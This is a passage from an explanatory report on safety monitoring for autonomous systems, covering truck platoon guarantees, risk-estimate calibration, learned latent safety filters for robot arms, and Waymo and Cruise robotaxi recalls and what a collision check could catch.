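If its wheel-speed sensors fail, the leader can guarantee only 4 km/h, so the follower drops back to the longer gap. If the radio delay exceeds 300 ms, the follower cannot guarantee either gap, and the trucks have to stop driving as a platoon. The follower is responsible for the safety of both trucks because it can still bring the platoon to a safe state if the radio link fails.

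Reich and colleagues define the safe gap with the RSS formula, which subtracts the leader's braking distance. At 80 km/h, if the leader can brake at 6 m/s², an error of 2 km/h in its reported speed changes the gap by about 2 m, and an error of 4 km/h by about 4 m, so the sensor failure adds only about 2 m to the gap. The leader's braking ability matters more. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) suggests that the leader should report it, so that the follower doesn't have to assume the best possible brakes. If the follower would otherwise have assumed 8 m/s², a reliable report of 6 m/s² shortens the gap by about 10 m.

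ConSerts are an early form of a broader idea, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes a DDI as a machine-readable safety case that engineers maintain throughout a component's life. It contains the component's safety requirements, the arguments that it meets them, and the supporting evidence. The trucks carry a reduced version with only what they need for their checks on the road.

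These checks cannot replace the original hazard analysis. *DEIS* (2021), a paper from the European project that developed DDIs, describes doing that analysis during operation as "today hardly conceivable". The trucks combine guarantees that their engineers prepared, so they cannot identify a hazard that nobody considered.

### How precise is 54.08%?

ConSerts use yes-or-no conditions, so a radio delay of 299 ms passes and one of 301 ms fails. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) argues that such conditions may not capture the uncertainty of real traffic. It uses a Bayesian network instead to estimate the probabilities of six states of a simulated platoon, from fully safe to a critical failure of perception.

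In one case, a vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h when its neural network mistook a 30 km/h sign for a 60 km/h sign. A separate test flagged the image as unlike the training data, and the Bayesian network calculated a 54.08% probability of critical failure. Without the flag, the probability would have been 4.07%, and "fully safe" would have been the most likely state. Two of the test's eight flags were false alarms, as the neural network had read the sign correctly.

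The two decimal places in 54.08% overstate the precision of the estimate. Across 16 reported cases, the network produced only four different sets of probabilities, which depended on whether the image was flagged and whether the vehicle appeared to be within the speed limit, while the other conditions stayed fixed. The researchers also did not compare the 54.08% with how often such situations lead to harm.

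The fog example shows how uncertainty multiplies when a calculation combines several guesses. If the 20% miss rate could really be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and the brakes' 10% failure rate anywhere from 3% to 30%, then the collision rate could be anywhere from 0.00015 to 0.015 a minute, a hundredfold range that would be hidden if only the central estimate of 0.002 were shown.

### Has anyone calibrated the estimates?

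Estimates are well calibrated if events with an estimated probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of software that estimates the collision risk of each path a car could take. In simulated towns not used in its training, paths with an estimated risk of 35% led to collisions 24% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating other road users as independent is an approximation.

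The estimates were too high, but they still improved the car's decisions. On 85 simulated routes, its driving score rose from 57.6 to 62.9 when it used the estimates to choose among its planned paths, and to 70.7 when it also received information from roadside sensors.

None of these studies compared its estimates with real accidents.

| Work | Source of the probabilities | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hartsell and colleagues | Simulated scenarios | Collisions in other simulated runs |
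| Arshadizadeh and colleagues | Bayesian network combined with a test of camera images | Sample cases, without collision data |
| Li and colleagues | Predictor trained on simulated traffic | Collisions in unfamiliar simulated towns |
| Gezer and colleagues, described below | Researchers' own judgement | No calibration against accident data |

Designers can check part of the calculation without waiting for crashes. In the fog example, the car is expected to approach an obstacle too fast about once every 50 minutes. Measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 100 such events, or some 83 hours of driving in fog. This would test the estimate for perception, and staged emergencies could test the brakes separately.

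### Is a ranking enough?

Defenders of uncalibrated estimates reply that a system often needs to know only which option is safer. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to a simulated ship entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund. At points along each possible route, a Bayesian network estimates the likelihood and severity of a collision or grounding. Other methods also include severity; *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026), for example, allows different severity functions for frontal and side collisions.

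Gezer and colleagues give five levels of severity the weights 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each hazard, they multiply each weight by the probability of that severity, add the results and divide by 256. They then treat the hazards as independent and combine them into an index between 0 and 1. The ship may not pass through any point where the index exceeds 0.15. Each calculation takes 0.19 milliseconds, so the planner can do almost 90,000 in the 16.7 seconds available for a new plan.

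Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and intend its values only for comparing situations, not for predicting how often accidents happen. If the values were real probabilities, the limit would be alarming. With collision as the only hazard, a point with a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (a category that includes deaths) and a 20% chance of a critical one would score exactly 0.15 and pass.

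If every risk estimate is ten times too high, the safest route still has the lowest estimate. But when the planner weighs risk against distance, the error can change which route it chooses. Leaving turns aside, Gezer and colleagues' planner minimizes 0.1 times a route's length plus 90 times its accumulated risk, which is the average risk index multiplied by the length.

| | 1,000 m route, average index 0.01 | 1,500 m route, average index 0.004 |
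|---|---|---|
| Cost with the original estimates | 1,000 | 690 |
| Cost if every index is ten times lower | 190 | 204 |

The longer route is safer in both rows, but the ship takes it only with the original estimates. Whether a route meets a fixed limit such as 0.15 also depends on the actual values. The ranking can be wrong too if the errors differ between hazards. If the network overestimates the risk of collision but not of grounding, the ship may steer away from other vessels and towards rocks.

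Engineers who distrust numerical risk estimates can use categories instead. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) proposes models that divide a robot's possible states into safe, risky and unlabelled, and describe which events lead from one state to another. This avoids false precision, but gives the robot less information for choosing between two risky options.

Schneider, Reich and colleagues suggest using imperfect risk estimates to adjust speeds and distances, while a simpler safety layer, built by conventional methods, remains responsible for preventing harm. In the fog example, that layer is the radar braking. If the car underestimates the risk and does not slow down, the brakes have to intervene about once every 50 minutes instead of once every 400.

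## Can the safety model be learned from data?

Every model described so far starts from hand-chosen variables, such as a gap, a speed or a bank angle. That works for collisions, but not for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag folds, where they lie inside it and how they slide over each other, most of which the robot's cameras can't see. Nobody has a short equation for spilling sweets, tearing a bag or toppling a stack of dishes.

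Anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled onto a table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this human ability to recognise failures. People label pictures of failures, and a computer learns from recordings how a robot's actions lead to them.

### How much of the model to learn

The most cautious option is to keep the physical model and learn only its error. Engineers could drive the delivery robot over many floors, record how far its braking differs from the prediction, and fit a Gaussian process to the differences. This statistical method gives an estimate and its uncertainty, which grows as conditions differ more from those in the data. Suppose the estimated braking on a damp floor is 1.6 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.1. The monitor can subtract two standard deviations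 and use 1.4 m/s², so the robot needs 1.83 m to stop from 2 m/s.

The original guarantee holds as long as the true braking stays within the margin. This requires the robot to measure whatever changes the braking. If the robot cannot detect oil, the Gaussian process will predict the same braking, with the same confidence, on an oily floor as on a clean one.

When an exact table of safe states would be too large, engineers can also keep the physical model and learn the safe set. A neural network can approximate the table's values, but it may rate a state as safe when harm is already inevitable. Unless someone verifies the network separately, engineers have only an error rate measured in tests instead of a proof of safety.

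Latent safety filters go furthest and learn the whole model from camera images.

### From pictures to a safety value

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 sequences of robot movements. In 1,000 of them the robot moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled. They labelled the failures by hand and then built the filter in five steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state. None of these numbers has to correspond to a named quantity such as speed.
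2. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Together, the two networks form a world model.
3. A classifier learns which latent states are failures. It returns a negative number for pictures with spilled sweets and a positive one for the rest.
4. The computer applies the reachability recursion, with the classifier's output as the margin to harm and the world model in place of physics. The result is a safety value V for each latent state, and a fallback that always picks the action with the highest V.
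5. During operation, the filter predicts where the main controller's next command would lead. If V is too low there, the fallback takes over.

The latent state for the bag has almost 100,000 numbers, so no table could hold V. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, in which networks improve by trial and error. All the trials ran inside the world model, so this step didn't involve spilling any real sweets.

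V can turn negative before the classifier detects a failure. When a simulated robot knocked over two blocks, V was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues tested learned filters on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, where they could compare the results with the exact answer. They picked 250 starting states from which a perfect controller would always keep the car safe. A filter that knew the car's equations but learned V kept the car safe for 246 of these states, and a filter that learned everything from images did so for 240. In this small problem, approximating V therefore caused four failures, and learning from images caused another six.

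In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The comparison filter in the table, SQRL, estimates the probability of a future failure and intervenes when that probability exceeds a set limit.

| Controller, 50 runs each | Succeeded | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
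| Main controller alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter prevented almost half of the failures without stopping the robot from working, but a failure rate of 20% would still be far too high for dangerous tasks.

With the real bag, the researchers deliberately trained a bad main controller. It learned from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With the seal removed, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four lost a single sweet. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in one lift without the filter and did the same with it, so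 the filter did not hinder it.

Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. Even a perfect calculation of V would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure in the world as its model represents it.

### Confident and wrong

The filter was trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the prediction network had no training data showing that they move differently.

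*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without any recordings of a simulated car entering one forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, it generated images of the car jumping out of the area to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

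Planning makes such errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose ten actions are available and all of them lead to harm, with a true V of −0.1. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of the ten will average about +0.2. The filter will wrongly classify at least one action as safe, and the fallback will choose the action whose value is most overestimated. A planner that compares thousands of actions will typically select one with an even larger overestimate.

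### Disagreement between models

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, adds a group of small networks (five in the robot experiments) that all predict the next latent state. The networks start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to match where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little. UNISafe treats strong disagreement between the predictions as a failure, just like a spill, and V then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

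They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failed | Did not finish | Commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without disagreement check | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but it overrode five times as many commands. The table doesn't show how many overrides were necessary, though the rise in unfinished runs suggests that many were not. The cruder measure also reacts to ordinary randomness, which more data would not remove, and it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

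On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of commands that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more often, overriding 19% of commands compared with the plain filter's 8%. The effect is large, but the replayed commands were fixed, whereas a person or a planner would react to being overridden.

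The disagreement check helps more when the training data is patchy. In one car experiment with data from 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, the check raised the accuracy of V from 84% to 93%, with safe and unsafe states weighted equally. With 500 random drives, accuracy was 97% with or without the check.

UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out recordings to bound an error rate. This gives a statistical guarantee that familiar situations will rarely exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. The guarantee does not limit how often unfamiliar dangers stay below the threshold, and no calibration could, because there are no recordings of such dangers.

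Networks that learn from the same recordings can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on normal driving and then added a slippery patch where the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed no more inside the patch than outside it, and the car crashed. This is the same problem as the delivery robot's on the wet floor, but with a learned model instead of the braking formula.

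Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. When the two differ, the filter searches the neighbourhood of its next prediction for the lowest V and acts on that value. The difference rose sharply in the slippery patch, and the car turned away in time.

They then ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images by two thirds of a second, the best rival filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. UNISafe had the fewest failures in a simulated test with similar disturbances, but the robot often stalled.

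The guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the neighbourhood that the filter searches, which again is not the same as limiting harm. With the settings from the tomato test, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds this neighbourhood in no more than 45% of the steps, plus an allowance of 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 62%. Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal safety guarantee. It also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first error brings down the tower.

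### Dangers missing from the latent state

Some mistakes happen because the filter lacks information it needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained with colour and thermal images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. One trained on colour images alone failed in 85% of trials.

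Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. A simple classifier judged from colour images whether the wax was too hot and was right 87% of the time. But most of the images showed safe conditions, and weighting safe and unsafe images equally lowered its accuracy to 63%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the colour images supplied about 22% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was too hot, and the thermal images 80%. They found that using the thermal camera only during training made a colour-only filter safer but also more cautious.

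An encoder can also discard a danger that is clearly visible in the camera image, because world models learn to predict what comes next, and an encoder can do that well while dropping details that matter for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and one block whose position changed between runs. Each filter's threshold was set so that it should accept at most about 2% of hazardous actions.

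| Where the filter's latent state came from | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The ordinary world model's latent state did not capture the block's position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, its filter never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. A better classifier could not have fixed this, because any classifier must give the same decision to two scenes with the same latent state. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of the pairs. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, and the share of runs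 ending in a collision with a wall fell from 37% to 6%.

The 2% limit is the strongest guarantee of any of these latent filters because it concerns hazardous actions. It holds if new hazards resemble those used for calibration and braking works from every state the filter treats as recoverable. But it is an average over all hazards, so it can hold while 15% of the block hazards get through. It also applies to each action separately. If a planner proposes 50 hazardous actions and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so the limit does not strictly cover the planner's runs in the last column.

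### From simulation to a real humanoid

A filter trained in simulation must also work with real cameras and motors. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained latent filters for a walking robot that had to avoid bins. The table gives the share of runs with a collision. The figures for the real robot come from ten set-ups, before any retraining on real recordings.

| Filter's sensors | Simulation | Real robot |
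|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 18% | 20% |

The real set-ups were harder, since Li always put a bin close to the robot's direct path. Even so, the camera filter lost most of its value, while the laser scanner, which measures distance directly, kept much more of it. Ten set-ups are too few for precise rates, but they suggest that designers should train a model on images only for what they cannot measure. Here the harm was coming too close to a bin, which a simple formula can express.

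### Forecasting the violation itself

A monitor can predict only a safety-relevant quantity, without using a world model. In a University of Ottawa thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) compared neural networks that forecast safety violations from a system's recent behaviour and surroundings. The test cases were a simulated car and a simulated aircraft taxiing along a centreline. For the aircraft, one forecast quantity was its distance from the line.

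The networks predict a range instead of a single number. For example, a forecast might put the aircraft within 2 m of the line with 90% probability and within 3 m with 99%. If the limit is 2.5 m, a monitor that uses the 99% figure will raise the alarm and one that uses the 90% figure will not. Using the higher figure means fewer missed violations but more false alarms. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed to forecast series of measurements, predicted imminent violations best, and its demands on the onboard computer were acceptable.

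The percentages in these forecasts are also learned, so they aren't guaranteed to be accurate in conditions unlike the training data. A forecast also doesn't provide a fallback. Sharifi assumes the system already has one, such as stopping on the hard shoulder.

### Would a larger world model help?

The robots in these experiments used world models trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings of one task. Large generative world models learn from much more varied data, which might include stiff bags and slippery floors. That would help with unfamiliar situations, but not with a temperature that the camera cannot detect.

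Large world models are also harder to check. Seo and colleagues say that training several copies of one is impractical, which is partly why they use small networks beside it, but they acknowledge that these may not reflect the main model's true uncertainty. The checks also have to fit within the robot's control cycle. Cao and Bansal's filter already takes about 40 of the 67 milliseconds in each cycle, even with a small model on a powerful graphics processor. Cao and Bansal also note that monitors based on world models can detect unsafe behaviour, but that detecting it is not enough to determine how the robot should intervene.

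## What happens when the model leaves something out?

The F-16 guardrails allowed small load overshoots because their model of the aircraft's response was slightly inaccurate, and a more accurate model would fix that. Other failures happen because something is missing from the model. A driverless car may correctly predict how it and every nearby vehicle will move and still drive into roadworks, because its software does not treat the lane as closed.

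The clearest public examples come from robotaxis. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed several such reports in 2025 and 2026.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) lists 13 such events in April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes 11 more incidents from the autumn.

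| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided on a recall |
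| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software and resumed freeway trips from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November |

In the June report, Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software didn't recognise the cones as a closure, the closure was missing from its model. If it recognised the closure but rated something in the open lane as more dangerous, the closure was in the model with too small a penalty. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, so it is not public which part of the software failed, or what the result of any onboard safety check was as the cars drove between the cones.

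A monitor that checks only for collisions would probably have approved the move. An empty closed lane has no vehicles or people to hit, so by the standards of RSS or the Munich method it is safer than the busy lane beside it.

If a worker steps out from behind a parked truck 40 m ahead, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) cannot stop in time. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 128 m. To stop within 40 m, it would have to be travelling at 16 m/s or less. A monitor could enforce that lower speed by assuming that hidden people may walk into the lane. But on an ordinary stretch of freeway, the same assumption would make every car brake hard for a truck parked on the shoulder, so the monitor first has to detect the work zone.

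The June software moved in this direction by slowing the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. The autumn incidents show that these changes did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether they reduced it would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after.

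Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. By the formula used earlier for clean driving records, 11 entries without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision is below about 24% per entry. That limit also assumes the entries were independent, but three cars entered the same closure on Highway 101 on 5 November.

### Removing the road from the service

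California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo is still working on a repair for the closed-lane problem (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). For now, the remedy is to carry no passengers on freeways.

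This narrows the operational design domain without changing the model, much like restricting the delivery robot to dry floors while its monitor keeps the old braking figure. Engineers can apply the restriction immediately, without first finding the fault, and it is easy to enforce because the map shows which roads are freeways. But ordinary streets have roadworks too, and if the same gap affects the cars there, only their lower speed reduces the danger.

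Waymo had used the same kind of remedy in the spring. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a lane too flooded to cross. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a repair. Weather limits are harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, because water can collect on a road that was dry when the trip began.

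To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company is still testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel, and that the state has set no timetable.

### Instructions from police officers

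The California ban also followed an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris ahead. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it.

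When a police car swerves across the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back, a gap on the shoulder may still be wide enough to drive through without touching anything. Driving through it is unsafe because the swerving is a signal to stay behind, which a distance formula doesn't include. A human driver who has never seen this maneuver, called a traffic break, will usually still stay behind the police car.

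The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. This suggests that the car stopped following the directions when it could no longer detect the officer, though Claims Journal does not explain what the software did. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

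An officer in a junction also changes what everyone else is allowed to do. The Munich method assumes that others drive legally. If an officer waves cross traffic through a red light, those cars are moving legally, but a model that includes the light and not the officer may predict that they will wait. The monitor could then approve a path across theirs.

### School buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until children have finished getting on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in much more detail than it explained the closed-lane failures.

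The software had a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive past to clear the way. Retesting the feature alone would not have exposed the fault, because the feature had not changed.

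Waymo also states that the sensors and functions for avoiding people and collisions remained "fully functional" while the cars passed the buses. No collisions resulted. This is the most direct evidence in these cases that a collision check can miss a violation, because a car can be able to avoid a child in front of it and still break the rule that exists because a child may appear too late for anyone to stop.

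Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December, but the violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year, and reported five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

On 12 January 2026 a different part of the system, the remote assistance, failed. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary.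 Five human drivers also passed the bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but does not say how many there were. The weekly rate may still have fallen, because the software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before that date and almost a year passed afterwards. But the later incidents show that the correction did not prevent all illegal passing of school buses.

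Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo replied that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

### When pulling over causes the harm

The main danger in the Waymo incidents was that no fallback started, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the fallback itself injured someone.

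A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to do a technical investigation and published the findings in January 2024.

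Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car carried out the fallback planned for that kind of accident and pulled over. Pulling over is sensible after a light knock from the side, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a traffic lane. But when a person is under the car, any movement can injure them further.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras until the final stop. Exponent found that the software briefly detected her legs while the car was pulling over, but did not classify or track either the woman or her legs. A collision check that works from a list of tracked objects therefore had no person to avoid, and the path to the kerb may have looked clear. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

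A better rule for choosing the fallback would account for uncertainty about the impact. Suppose the penalty is 1 for staying in the lane after a light knock, because another vehicle might hit the car, and 1,000 for moving with a person underneath. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in a thousand. A program that acts on the most likely type of impact would pull over even if that chance were 40%. ACAS X avoids this mistake by averaging the penalties over all the possible positions of the other aircraft.

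Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 10-million-mile test would have had a 37% chance of containing no such crash at the higher rate, and a 90% chance at the lower one. Road testing could therefore easily have missed the fault, but an engineer could have found it without any driving by asking what would happen if someone were under the car.

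### How do the cars compare with human drivers?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Two published studies made similar comparisons using earlier data. Kusano and colleagues (2025), all from Waymo, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, did the same for liability claims over 25.3 million miles. We calculated the table's confidence ranges for the insurance figures from the number of claims, treating the human benchmark as exact.

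| Comparison | Reduction against human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, 56.7 million miles | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 56.7 million miles | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Property damage claims, 25.3 million miles (9 claims, 78 expected) | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury claims, 25.3 million miles (2 claims, 26 expected) | 92% | 72% to 99% |

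The reductions are too large to be luck. The insurance study is the more independent of the two because people outside Waymo file the claims, although Waymo staff took part in the study. The range for serious injuries is wide because they are rare, and neither study covers enough miles to show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the 2013 US rate used earlier, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles.

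Both studies also end before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. They are good evidence about city streets but contain almost nothing about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

### Why a good average can hide a gap

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, both on ordinary roads and in closed lanes. Suppose also that a robotaxi has 0.8 on ordinary roads, which is 80% fewer, but 200 in closed lanes, which is 50 times as many. It drives in closed lanes for only one mile in 10,000.

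| Per 100 million miles | Miles driven | Human crashes | Robotaxi crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.99 million | 399.96 | 80 |
| Closed lanes | 10,000 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Total | 100 million | 400 | 82 |

The gap lowers the overall reduction only from 80% to 79.5%. The robotaxi prevents 318 injury crashes but is still far too dangerous near roadworks, where most of the people at risk are workers who never chose to ride in it.

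In practice, the gap can be even harder to see. A car that enters a closed lane without injuring anyone does not add to the crash count, so the 11 autumn incidents did not change Waymo's crash record. Regulators found the pattern by counting how often cars entered closed lanes.

A systematic gap also spreads differently from an ordinary human mistake. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way, as seven did on one day in May. If the number of trips through closed lanes grows tenfold, so will the number of failures. But unlike a driving lesson for a human driver, one successful repair can correct the whole fleet.

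These crash rates strongly support keeping robotaxis on the roads where they have proved safer, but give little reason to let them back onto freeways before Waymo repairs the fault. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is consistent with both conclusions.

### Which omissions could a collision check catch?

The incidents involve different kinds of omission, and in most of them a collision check would act late or not at all.

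| What the system lacked | Incident | What a collision check could do |
|---|---|---|
| A place it must not enter | Closed freeway lanes | Brake for a worker or truck once the sensors detect it, but not prevent the entry |
| A consequence of driving on | Flooded lane | Stop the car if designers make deep water count as an obstacle |
| The priority of a rule | School buses in autumn 2025 | Brake for a child in the road, but not keep the car waiting |
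| The meaning of an instruction | Traffic break and hand signals | Avoid other vehicles, if it does not assume that they obey the traffic lights |
| A correct answer from a person | School bus in January 2026 | Brake for a child in the road, but not correct the answer |
| A person in contact with the car | Cruise | Block the movement, if the software keeps track of people who disappear under the car |

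Of these cases, the Cruise case is the best suited to a collision check, because the harm was physical contact with a person. The check would need either sensors that cover the space under the car or a rule that a person who disappears beside the car may be underneath it. Even when the sensors can detect the person, a check may act too late. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

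Designers could add the school-bus rule to the monitor, as the Munich researchers did with stop lines. The monitor could then keep a car stopped for as long as its cameras detect an extended stop arm. This would have prevented the 2025 fault, in which the software moved the car to clear the way for the bus. It would have prevented the January 2026 error only if the monitor had detected the stop arm by itself and the remote assistant could not overrule it.

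Under that last condition, if the monitor mistakes a roadside sign for a stop arm, the car will wait in the road until someone can override it. That person can also make the same mistake as the Michigan assistant.

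## Can a system notice that its model no longer fits?

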